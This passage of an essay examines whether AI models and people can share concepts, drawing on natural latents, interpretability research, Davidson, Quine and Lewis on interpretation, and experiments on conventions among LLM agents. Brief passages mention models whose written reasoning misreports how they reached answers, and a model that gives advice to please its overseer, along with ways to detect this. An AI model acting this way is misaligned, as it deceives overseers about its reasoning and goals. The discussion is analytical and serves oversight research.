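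A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058, so the exact bias must determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors more carefully reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

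This kind of result could help someone understand a neural network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) gives an example in which Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large network whose internals are messy. Suppose a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. Those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, though they may also encode other things. If the researcher can also estimate the activations from either batch alone, they encode approximately nothing besides the bias. She can check both conditions without knowing in advance how the network represents a die.

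The bias in this example is a less natural concept than it looks. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that if Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are, so the exact bias never becomes fully redundant. Half a bit is little compared with what a long run reveals, but coarser concepts can avoid even this loss. With enough tests, a yes-or-no variable such as the state of the pipe becomes as close to redundant as one likes. The post suggests that this may be part of why minds, languages and the genetic code use discrete symbols.

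### What the theorem requires

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from each observable alone and also explains everything that connects them. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how easily noise prevents this. If two random bits are identical except that the second is replaced with a fresh random bit 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative quantity can be worked out with certainty from each bit alone. If the bits differ 10% of the time, they share 0.53 bits, and even the simplest variable that fully explains their connection carries 0.87 bits about them. This extra information leaves room for agents to explain the same observations differently.

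Zheng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that a learner can identify hidden concepts if its data come from sufficiently diverse classes. Their proof does not assume a particular kind of concept or form of model.

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the agreement between the agents' predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had already described a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A million random bits go into a channel, and two agents predict what will come out. One is almost certain that the channel copies its input, and the other that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

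These agents' probability distributions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure. If the first 50 bits of output matched the input, the second agent would consider both views of the channel equally likely. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the second agent's is empty. One reader replied that this is unsurprising because the two agents have radically different beliefs about the channel. That is fair, and models trained on overlapping text probably don't differ in this way, but a small difference between two models' predictions still doesn't guarantee that their concepts match. Wentworth and Lorell say that a version of the theorem based on shortest descriptions avoids the problem.

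The agents must also divide their observations in the same way. Suppose the inspector measures bacteria at two places on the river, on Monday and on Tuesday. A normal count is 20. A leak at either place adds 200 to the counts there on both days, and rain on either day adds 60 to that day's counts at both places. Leaks and rain occur independently, and any single count is enough to determine whether there was a leak at that place and whether it rained that day.

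| How the agent divides the four counts | What the two parts have in common | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's counts and Tuesday's counts | The places, with or without leaks | Which places have a leak |
| Counts from the first place and counts from the second | The days, with or without rain | Which days had rain |

Two agents could agree exactly about all four counts and still find different natural latents, one for leaks and one for rain, neither of which is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents divide the counts in the same way.

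Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows several latents instead of one. Gillen and Chiang explain it in *A summary of condensation* (2026) with points on a chart that form four clusters in two groups. One latent can give the position of a cluster, and a more general one the position of its group. If two agents organise the points perfectly by the theory's standards, each latent, together with the more general ones above it, is a function of the other agent's corresponding set. Natural latents are the special case with one latent for all the observations. Perfect condensation is just as demanding as natural latents, since a single point must determine every latent above it.

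Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It doesn't provide the translation or show that a person could understand it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words go with which natural latents. They also expect everyday concepts such as cars and trees to need more complicated structures built from several latents. In the discussion of their post, one of them wrote that anyone who tries to apply these results directly to language models is probably deeply confused.

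The theorem guarantees that some concepts are shared, but not that what they represent is true of the world, because a language model's observations are pieces of text. Suppose thousands of web pages copied a mistaken limit of 50,000 for *E. coli* in rivers from one source. A reader could learn that limit from any of the pages, and it would explain why their advice matches, so it would be a natural latent of the text. Two models that both explained the pages' agreement would have to represent the mistaken limit, and it would translate smoothly from one model to the other.

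### The pointers problem

The inspector ultimately cares about swimmers' health, including that of swimmers nobody will ever check on, rather than counts or test results. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth similarly argues that human values generally concern latent variables in people's models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People care about how these things really are, rather than how they seem.

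He imagines an AI that learns what a person wants by showing her pictures from different possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of the worlds, a genocide is happening in a remote country. If none of the pictures show it, she may rank that world's pictures as highly as the others. If a few show mass graves on the news and she ranks those low, the AI may learn that she prefers that killings stay out of the news, since that would fit every ranking she gave.

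Wentworth points out that a person's values are defined within her own model of the world, which may be wrong. This makes it hard to have an AI pursue what she really values rather than her impression of it. Suppose she cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts her model will predict the world badly, but a better model has no variable for ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, each latent variable in a person's model stands for in reality, and what it would mean for the two to correspond.

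Externalism solves part of this problem. If "water" already referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry, an agent that knew chemistry could have given people the clean water they wanted, even if their model of it was poor. Externalism doesn't help with "ghost", because the word never referred to anything.

Natural latents might solve another part of the problem. Wentworth thinks that an alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could still recognise trees, because examining one tree tells you about others. But the guarantee covers only what the observations determine. People often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine, as a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post noted. One of Wentworth's examples is whether a smile expresses happiness or is a grimace. Such cases resemble the leaking pipe with a single test, where two agents can agree on everything observable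 yet share no variable for what matters.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside. People already know what it is like to find that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to revise their values when that happens. Demski wants the AI to learn how people think they should handle such discoveries, which may differ from how they do handle them. This is a sensible approach to cases like ghosts, but the AI would have to learn these standards from what people say and do, so the question of whether it has understood them would remain.

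### When several translations fit

Sometimes more than one translation passes the same test. Suppose model A has two internal states, *s* and *t*, and advises closing the beach whenever either is active. The inspector closes it if there is sewage or farm runoff in the water. If we translate *s* as "sewage" and *t* as "runoff", her reasoning and the model's always lead to the same advice. The same is true if we swap the translations, because the rule treats both kinds of pollution alike.

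*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, the model computes its output and we translate that output into the user's terms. In the second, we translate what the model started from into the user's terms and the user does the reasoning. The paper also requires a translation to be *sound*, meaning that a term and its translation apply to the same objects. For example, "red" can be translated into Latin as *rubrum*, but not as *unum*, which means "one".

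They then describe a network that classifies digits as even or odd using internal concepts with Latin labels, two of which are swapped. When the network sees a zero, the concept labelled *unum* ("one") is active, the concept labelled *nulla* ("none") is inactive, and the network answers *par* ("even"). If we translate *unum* as "zero" and *nulla* as "one", a person who reasons from the translated concepts also concludes that the digit is even. An overseer who trusted the labels' Latin meanings would think that the network had seen a one and called it even.

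Barbiero and colleagues mention two ways to select the right translation. Researchers can choose it in advance and train the network to use concepts in the intended sense. Or they can search for it after training with a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict from the network's internal states whether a concept applies. In the digit example, a probe would match *unum* with "zero", and the researchers could then swap the labels.

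Both methods need examples that separate the concepts. If every polluted sample in the data contained both sewage and runoff, no probe could tell which of them *s* represents. A sample with sewage and no runoff would show which, because only one of the two states would become active. The swap is therefore much less troubling than the reassignments in Putnam's argument, which no further observation could rule out. But the inspector has to think of running this test, and she has no reason to when the advice matches.

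### When the overseer lacks a concept

The natural latents theorem assumes that each agent's latent fully explains how the observables are related. A person may lack a concept needed for a full explanation. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies how a missing concept can make familiar ones seem to conflict.

In one thought experiment, someone believes that the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, travelling down towards the centre can bring someone closer to both poles at once. If a model locates things accurately because it also represents depth, its use of the two distances will look inconsistent to someone who lacks that concept.

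Parisini and colleagues define frustration by comparing signs. Let *r*₁₂ measure how similarly the model represents the two known concepts, with a negative value if they oppose each other. Let *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ measure how each known concept relates to a third direction inside the model, one that people have not labelled. The three are frustrated if

sign(*r*₁₂) ≠ sign(*r*₁₃ × *r*₂₃).

For the flat-Earther, *r*₁₂ is negative because the two distances oppose each other. Greater depth reduces both distances, so *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are also negative, and their product is positive, which doesn't match the sign of *r*₁₂. The measure gives more weight to directions that affect the model's answers. Ordinary similarity between vectors did not detect frustration in the experiments.

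In 600 artificial datasets, frustration made models less accurate if they had to base their answers on the known concepts alone. Unrestricted models did equally well whether the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them. Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment opposed each other, but a third concept, emotional intensity, rose with both. The second was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, where the wing pattern was the missing concept. In both tasks, frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers trained a new model that included the third concept.

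The evidence from the real tasks is weak, because both results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.0488). "Contradiction", the paper's word for frustration, is too strong, because three quantities can all oppose one another without any inconsistency. If three departments share a fixed budget, a larger share for one tends to mean smaller shares for the other two. A mismatch of signs is therefore a reason to look for a missing concept, but doesn't prove that there is one. In both tasks, the researchers also knew what was missing because they had left it out. An inspector who found such a mismatch in model A would still have to work out what the unlabelled direction represents, and she might have no word for it.

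## Interpreting a model by assuming it is mostly right

An inspector who wants to know what an unlabelled direction in model A represents has no dictionary to consult. In 1960 Quine asked how anyone could translate a human language without one. Donald Davidson took up the problem in the 1970s and argued that nobody can interpret a speaker without finding the speaker mostly right. If that applies to language models, understanding a model at all requires some agreement between the model and people.

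### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only what its speakers do and say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of a speaker who says "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist would have said "Lo, a rabbit!" in his place, so she tentatively translates his sentence that way.

This may be right for the whole sentence but still leave the meaning of the word "gavagai" open. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, mentions some of Quine's alternatives, such as undetached rabbit parts and brief stages in a rabbit's life. These are present wherever there is a rabbit, so anyone who points at the rabbit points at them too. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but she also has to guess which of the speaker's words means "the same". If she takes "gavagai"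 to mean "rabbit part", she can take the other word to mean "belongs to the same animal as", and his answers will fit as well as they would if "gavagai" meant "rabbit".

Quine called this problem the *indeterminacy of translation*. Two translation manuals can conflict and still fit everything that speakers would say in any situation. The problem affects whole sentences as well as words, because the linguist tests her manual as a whole and can make up for a change in one translation by changing others. Quine thought that behaviour contains all the facts about meaning, so he concluded that no fact makes one manual the right one. His rival translations all concern the rabbit in front of the speaker, whereas the shifted assignments in Putnam's argument can link a name to a different bottle.

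An overseer who knows a model only through its answers has the same kind of evidence as the linguist, though she can collect far more of it. Even though the model answers in English, she still has to interpret it, because she wants to find out whether its words mean what hers do. Davidson likewise argued that people have to interpret other speakers of their own language.

### Solving for belief and meaning together

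Davidson's *radical interpreter* also starts without knowing the speaker's language or beliefs. She has to say what would make each sentence true, while a translator could match the sentences of two languages without understanding either. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. She can know that someone holds a sentence true before she knows what it means.

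She reasons in three steps:

1. A speaker holds "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, when he can see a rabbit.
2. After many similar observations, she concludes that speakers of his language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
3. She infers that "Gavagai!" *is* true, when someone says it, if and only if that person can see a rabbit.

She then looks for rules about individual words that would give every sentence of the language such a condition, and tests the rules against what people say next.

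The last of the three steps moves from what people accept to what is true, and it would fail if they were usually mistaken. Which sentences a speaker accepts depends on what the speaker means by them and what the speaker believes. Suppose model A calls sample 2, which has a count of 110, contaminated. It might use "contaminated" to mean "over 100" and have the right count, or it might use the word to mean "over 126" and have misread the count as 130. If the inspector knew what the model meant, she could work out what it believed, and vice versa, but she can't work out either from the verdict alone.

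Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right about his surroundings, and in particular that he believes what she would believe in his place. Ludwig summarizes this as fixing belief in order to solve for meaning. The inspector assumes that model A has read the report correctly, so she infers that its limit for "contaminated" is below 110.

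She can revise this later. If dozens of other samples have counts between 105 and 120 and model A calls them clean, the better interpretation is that its limit is higher and it misread one report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that an interpreter can withdraw any particular belief she has attributed, but can't give up the principle. Without it, she could take "contaminated" to mean anything by crediting the model with strange enough beliefs.

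An interpreter who applies charity should still attribute a false belief when the speaker's history makes that more reasonable than attributing a true one, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But mistakes have to be exceptions. If the inspector's interpretation implied that model A was wrong about nearly everything, she should suspect the interpretation.

An inspector who decides what model A means by assuming it is mostly right has presupposed most of its agreement with her, so she can't count that agreement as evidence that they are both right. She needs verdicts she didn't use in the interpretation, such as verdicts on new samples, because those could have differed from hers.

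### Karl and all the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) replied to Davidson with a broader version of the problem. His interpreter wants to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. She starts with every physical fact about Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis was asking how the physical facts settle the facts about Karl's mind and language, to the extent that anything does, rather than proposing a practical method.

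Lewis lists six constraints, which he takes from common sense:

- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires roughly what he ought to, given his life.
- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** His sentences have meanings on which he and his usual partners in conversation try to speak truly and expect the same of each other.
- **Generativity.** A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
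- **Manifestation.** What he says normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
- **Triangle.** His beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis's version of charity allows for understandable mistakes. Karl and the interpreter should learn from evidence in roughly the same way, but they may have had different evidence. Suppose model A learned from thousands of web pages that water is safe to swim in up to a count of 50,000. Under a crude form of charity, the inspector would look for a meaning of "safe" that made the model's verdicts true. Lewis would let her conclude that the model means what she means by "safe" and has made the mistake she would have made if she had read only those pages. By this standard, two models can share an error and still be perfectly interpretable.

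Lewis also thought Davidson relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does before assigning meanings to his words. This is difficult with a model that only produces text. A model that can order laboratory tests or close a beach gives the interpreter more evidence, because she can ask what beliefs and goals would make those actions reasonable.

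### From charity to truth

Davidson drew a surprising conclusion from charity. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A speaker has a belief if and only if a fully informed interpreter, using the correct method, would conclude that she has it.
2. The method requires the interpreter to find most of the speaker's beliefs about her surroundings true.
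3. Therefore most of any speaker's beliefs about her surroundings are true.

If this works, nobody could be a brain in a vat that a computer has deceived about almost everything.

The philosopher Barry Stroud objected that the method guarantees only that the interpreter *takes* the speaker's beliefs to be true. The interpreter could be wrong about the same things. For example, two brains in vats could be wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each would interpret the other as believing that it has hands and that the day is sunny, and each would agree. They would understand each other perfectly even though most of what they agree on is false.

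Davidson seemed to answer this by imagining an *omniscient interpreter*:

1. An interpreter who knew everything about the world could interpret any speaker.
2. Using the same method as everyone else, this interpreter would find that the speaker mostly agreed with him.
3. All of the omniscient interpreter's beliefs are true.
4. Therefore most of the speaker's beliefs are true.

Thorpe describes an effective reply that replaces the omniscient interpreter with an "omni-ignorant" one, whose beliefs are all false. If this interpreter could also interpret any speaker, and interpretation requires agreement, then most of every speaker's beliefs are false. We could prefer the omniscient interpreter only if we already knew that speakers can't be massively mistaken, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Davidson published the omniscient interpreter argument in 1977 and, according to *On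 the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2009), retracted it 22 years later.

Thorpe thinks Davidson never needed it, because the interpreter's task is to explain what the speaker does in her actual surroundings. Suppose a cat's presence usually causes her to say, in Portuguese, "lá se vai um gato" ("there goes a cat"). An interpreter who is wrong about the cats has misidentified what needs explaining, just as someone with false beliefs about yesterday can't explain what happened yesterday. So the method requires him to find the real causes of what the speaker says. In the most basic cases, those causes are also what her sentences are about, so the sentences are mostly true.

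Thorpe adds that a method requiring only agreement would give contradictory results. Following it correctly, an omniscient interpreter would conclude that a certain speaker believes she has hands, while an omni-ignorant one would conclude that she doesn't believe this.

This answers Stroud's objection, but only for someone who already accepts that beliefs are whatever an ideal interpreter would attribute, a premise Thorpe doesn't defend. Agreement also matters less in this answer than it first seemed to. The beliefs are mostly true because of their connection to their causes, and the interpreter and speaker agree because both are right about the same things.

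The conclusion also doesn't rule out particular shared mistakes. A swapped label can still make the models and the inspector all wrong about sample 1 while most of their other beliefs are true. The conclusion may also redescribe the brain-in-a-vat scenario rather than refute it. Thorpe allows that someone could still be a brain in a vat and have mostly true beliefs about their surroundings, which might just be the workings of the computer. A language model might similarly be right about most things because its beliefs are about text.

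### Two creatures and a common cause

Any response has a long chain of causes, and a theory that ties meaning to causes has to specify which of them determines meaning. Ludwig (2020) points out in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* that when someone watches the news, the causes of her thoughts include the stimulation of her eyes, the light from the screen, the television, the cable, the station, the reported events and ultimately the Big Bang.

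Davidson's solution, *triangulation*, adds a second person. Suppose two people look at the same rabbit, respond to it in similar ways, and respond to each other's responses. The causal chains that lead to their responses meet at the rabbit, so they are thinking about the rabbit. Surveyors similarly locate a distant object by sighting it from two known places.

Two lions that stalk the same gazelle and react to each other also form a triangle. Davidson didn't think this was enough for thought, because thought also requires the idea that one can be mistaken. Communication gives people a use for that idea. If a friend says "Lo, a rabbit" when you can see the animal is a hedgehog, you have to decide whether he means something unusual by "rabbit" or has made a mistake. If he has used the word normally before and couldn't see the animal's head, a mistake is the better explanation.

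Ludwig objects that the causal chains often meet in more than one place. When two people watch television together, their common causes include the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable and everything further back. Davidson suggested choosing the nearest common cause, but here that would be the light, and the two people are thinking about the programme or the events it shows.

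Ludwig also doubts that a second person is necessary. A person alone can look at a table, turn away and look again, or see it and touch it, and so compare several responses to one thing. She can also discover errors, for example when a calculation leads to trouble and she checks it. Claudine Verheggen, whose account of triangulation Ludwig is discussing, replies that causes alone can never determine what a thought is about, whether one creature is involved or two. In her view, only creatures that already have the idea of error and talk to each other about shared things can determine it.

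### The river or the text

Models A and B don't triangulate during separate training, even if they learn from the same web pages. Neither responds to the other, and the nearest common cause of their verdicts is the text. The river is also a cause, because people measured it and wrote about it, but it comes earlier in the causal chain. So if the nearest common cause determines what a verdict is about, the models' verdicts are about the text.

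That rule would have the same result for people. An inspector who reads the report at her desk and a colleague who reads another copy are both responding to a text, yet their verdicts are about the water. A better test is how a reader responds on learning that the report is wrong about the river. If the inspector learns that a typing error turned 30 into 300, she withdraws her claim that the water is contaminated but still says that the report gives a count of 300. Language models can do this too, and their answers in such cases make more sense if "contaminated" applies to water than if it applies to reports. The test isn't decisive, because the models learned this pattern from people who were talking about water, and Davidson might not accept a copied pattern as a grasp of error.

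The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues instead that a language model doesn't refer to anything outside itself but builds a coherent world of its own. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson objects to this using Davidson's argument that we can't make sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours, or of a scheme of concepts wholly cut off from ours. For Denson, a model's words are about the one world that it shares with us, even if imperfectly. This fits the river case, where people can correct the model's statements by testing the water, but it leaves open which part of that world a particular word refers to.

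Tools can move the point where the causal chains meet. The table assumes that both models respond in similar ways.

| Arrangement | Nearest cause the models share | Do they respond to each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training on the same web pages | The pages | No |
| Both read one laboratory report | The report | No |
| Both read one sensor and exchange messages | The sensor's output | Yes |
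| Each tests the water with its own instrument and they compare results | The water | Yes |

In the last arrangement, the models come closest to Davidson's triangle. Each instrument sends its model only numbers, but human eyes send the brain only nerve signals, and we don't conclude from this that people think only about nerve signals. If the two instruments' readings differ, the models have a reason to check which reading is wrong. With a single sensor, the models are more like the two people watching television, and their conversation won't reveal a fault in the sensor.

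It is less clear how much such an encounter could change what a model's words mean. Davidson held that an exact replica of himself, created by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no thoughts because it would lack the necessary history with people and things. A model that uses instruments for an afternoon acquires a little of this history, but if its weights stay the same, it retains none of it afterwards except through records it can read. In his account, Davidson doesn't say how much history is enough.

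### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can inspect a model's internals far more completely than a human brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using this access to find out what a system believes and wants. His interpreter starts with the computational facts: the model's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Davidson's interpreter has behaviour to work from, and Lewis's has all the physical facts.

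Chalmers is looking for *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that sample 1 is contaminated or wanting it to be. He argues that finding a model's concepts isn't enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Finding a complete proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents "the river is contaminated" might believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it. Chalmers allows attitudes in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat has a goal, to avoid the question of whether models have minds.

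The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers draws on two principles that many theories of mental content share to decide what an internal state represents. *Information* concerns what usually activates the state, and *use* concerns its effects. If a state in model A activates when reports give high counts, and artificially strengthening it makes the model warn swimmers, both principles suggest that it represents contamination. Information works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

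Current methods provide parts of such a log. Probes can read the board position from the activations of a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When researchers changed the activations representing a black piece on one square to represent a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered position. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because it shows that the network was using the information.

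Other results are more fragile. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". In 2024 Anthropic researchers extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half seemed interpretable, but Claude itself provided the interpretations. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but those sentences often misreport how the model reached its answer.

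Probes also depend on a form of charity. To train one, researchers take examples for which they know whether a proposition is true and look for internal states that vary with its truth, which assumes that the model is mostly right about those examples. Suppose they relied on the same web pages as the model and wrongly labelled every river with a count under 50,000 as safe. The probe might score very well, and they would report that they had found the model's knowledge of which rivers are safe, even though the model and the labels were both wrong.

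### When several attributions fit

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises Quine's problem again. If a system's attitudes are whichever ones best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets may do so equally well. A thought log would then have no single sequence of beliefs and goals to record, and its contents would depend on choices the interpreter had already made. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this view of attitudes or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

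Davidson accepted some indeterminacy and compared it to measuring temperature. One theory can assign a day 10 degrees Celsius and another 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and both are right because they capture the same pattern, which is what matters. In his 2011 essay, Ludwig finds this hard to accept for meaning. A simple formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but an interpreter can see that a rabbit and a rabbit part are different things. If one theory says a word refers to rabbits and another says it refers to rabbit parts, they appear to disagree about what the speaker is talking about.

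Lewis was more optimistic. He conceded that the parts of a sentence might have no unique meaning, and that in some cases several interpretations would fit the constraints, all imperfectly. But he refused to believe that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. This is a statement of faith, which he called his "credo", but the 2026 abstract gives no example of two perfect interpretations.

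Many apparent cases are only gaps in the evidence. Suppose model A advises closing the beach. It may want to protect swimmers and believe the water is dangerous, or it may want to please the inspector and believe she favours closure. Both explanations fit as long as the inspector is right about the water. They predict different advice when she wrongly thinks the water is clean, and researchers could create such a case. They could also look inside the model and check whether its advice depends on a state that tracks the bacteria count or on one that tracks her opinion.

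Access to internals gives the interpreter evidence that Quine's linguist didn't have. It can show that a model writes "clean" while an internal state used in its other calculations encodes a count of 300. It can also distinguish two models that would answer every possible question the same way, if one compares each count with 126 and the other matches each report to similar ones from training. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, suggests that similar evidence about people, from psychology and neuroscience, challenges Davidson's view that an ordinary observer can observe everything relevant to meaning. But the interpreter still has to decide whether a difference in processing is a difference in meaning.

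A model's internals alone also don't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". A state that is active whenever a text mentions a rabbit is also active whenever the text mentions something with rabbit parts. Researchers might find that the model represents "part of a rabbit" by combining this state with another state that is also active for "part of a car". That would be a good reason to interpret the original state as "rabbit", but only if simple states usually stand for whole, familiar things. The activations don't establish this assumption, though Lewis's later preference for natural referents would support it.

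Chalmers acknowledges that the environment also matters. In the case of the clerk who mixed up two reports, the models' thought logs could match line by line even though their beliefs were about different water. Chalmers suggests that a log could instead use descriptions that don't depend on such outside facts, replacing "water" with "the clear liquid around here", for example. Each model's entry would then be something like "the water in the report I was given is contaminated". The inspector would have to ask the clerk which water that was.

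## How agreement settles what a word means

An interpreter tries to find out what a word means, but something must first have given the word that meaning. English speakers use "contaminated" for dirty water, and each relies on the others to do the same, though the letters would suit clean water equally well. In his 1969 book *Convention*, Lewis explained how such an arrangement can begin and persist even if nobody proposes it.

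### Two flags and a beach

Suppose a technician tests the river every morning, and a lifeguard who can't see the results has to open or close the beach. The technician can fly a striped flag or a plain one. Clean and contaminated mornings are equally common, and both people want the beach closed on exactly the contaminated ones. Neither flag means anything yet. The table gives the share of mornings on which each combination of plans leads to the right decision.

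| Technician's plan | Close on striped, open on plain | Open on striped, close on plain | Always close | Always open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped if contaminated, plain if clean | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plain if contaminated, striped if clean | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always striped | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always plain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two of the 16 combinations, which Lewis called signalling systems, work every time. They are equally good, and a person who switched from one alone would make the outcome worse, so each has a reason to continue as long as the other does. If the technician always flies the striped flag and the lifeguard always closes the beach, neither can improve the outcome by switching alone, but the flag carries no information about the water.

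On Lewis's definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if nearly everyone keeps to it, expects the others to keep to it, and prefers to keep to it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that everyone would have preferred if the others had kept to that instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

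The technician and the lifeguard could talk about which system to use. The first speakers of a language couldn't, which is why Quine had doubted that language could rest on convention. Lewis answered that precedent can establish a convention without discussion. Suppose the technician happens to fly the striped flag on the first contaminated morning, and the lifeguard happens to close the beach. The next time, each has some reason to expect the other to repeat what worked, and every further success strengthens that expectation.

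Some weeks later, the technician misreads a count of 300 as 30 and flies the plain flag. The plain flag now means that the water is clean, so the signal is false, even though the lifeguard accepts it and opens the beach. Under the other convention, the same signal would have been true.

This assumes that the flag is a report. "The water is contaminated" and "close the beach" fit the pair's behaviour equally well, but the second is an order, which can't be false. Lewis distinguished reports from orders by who has to use judgement. The flag works as a report if the lifeguard decides what to do about contaminated water, and as an order if the technician decides and the lifeguard only carries out the decision.

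### Language models in the naming game

Copies of a language model can also settle on a shared choice through precedent, as Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired copies at random within groups of 24. Each copy picked one of ten letters without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the copy's last five interactions but never mentioned a group, so nothing encouraged agreement beyond the pair.

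Matches were rare at first, but then one letter spread until every copy chose it. Three of the four models tested reached this point by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies converged at about the same speed.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when the copies of a model had no initial preference. Given only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 at first chose each about half the time. But a copy that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across a whole group, such differences favoured M.

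The word a group settles on depends on the model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups that had to choose between "her" and "his". Groups based on Qwen or Phi settled on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although individual agents had nearly identical preferences at the start. In large enough groups, the same word won every time the group converged.

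To test how firmly a group held its convention, Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents, which always played the other letter. Committed agents could overturn the convention when they made up as little as 2% of a Llama 3 group, but in Llama 2 groups it took up to 67%. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%. The threshold also depends on the committed agents' positions in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents in networks where some had many more contacts than others. In the most uneven network, the median share needed to overturn a convention was 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest.

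These groups meet much of Lewis's definition, because each agent keeps to a letter while the others do and changes when enough of them change. But some groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on the less favoured letter switched to the other one without any committed agents. Those groups had no alternative that they would also have kept to, which Lewis requires.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the convergence was spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most identified it as a coordination game in which the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many predicted that play would settle on one choice. The models might therefore have been reproducing published findings about such games, which would look the same as spontaneous convergence.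 Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code reduces an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, so it is trivial that the agent picks that word again.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) answer that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and doesn't explain agreement across the group. Different pairs match on different letters at first, so if every agent kept its first successful letter, the group would never converge. When the researchers asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. Most published naming games involve large populations, so these answers are evidence against recall. A model following the textbook advice to repeat a successful choice would also have no reason to adopt a committed minority's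 choice.

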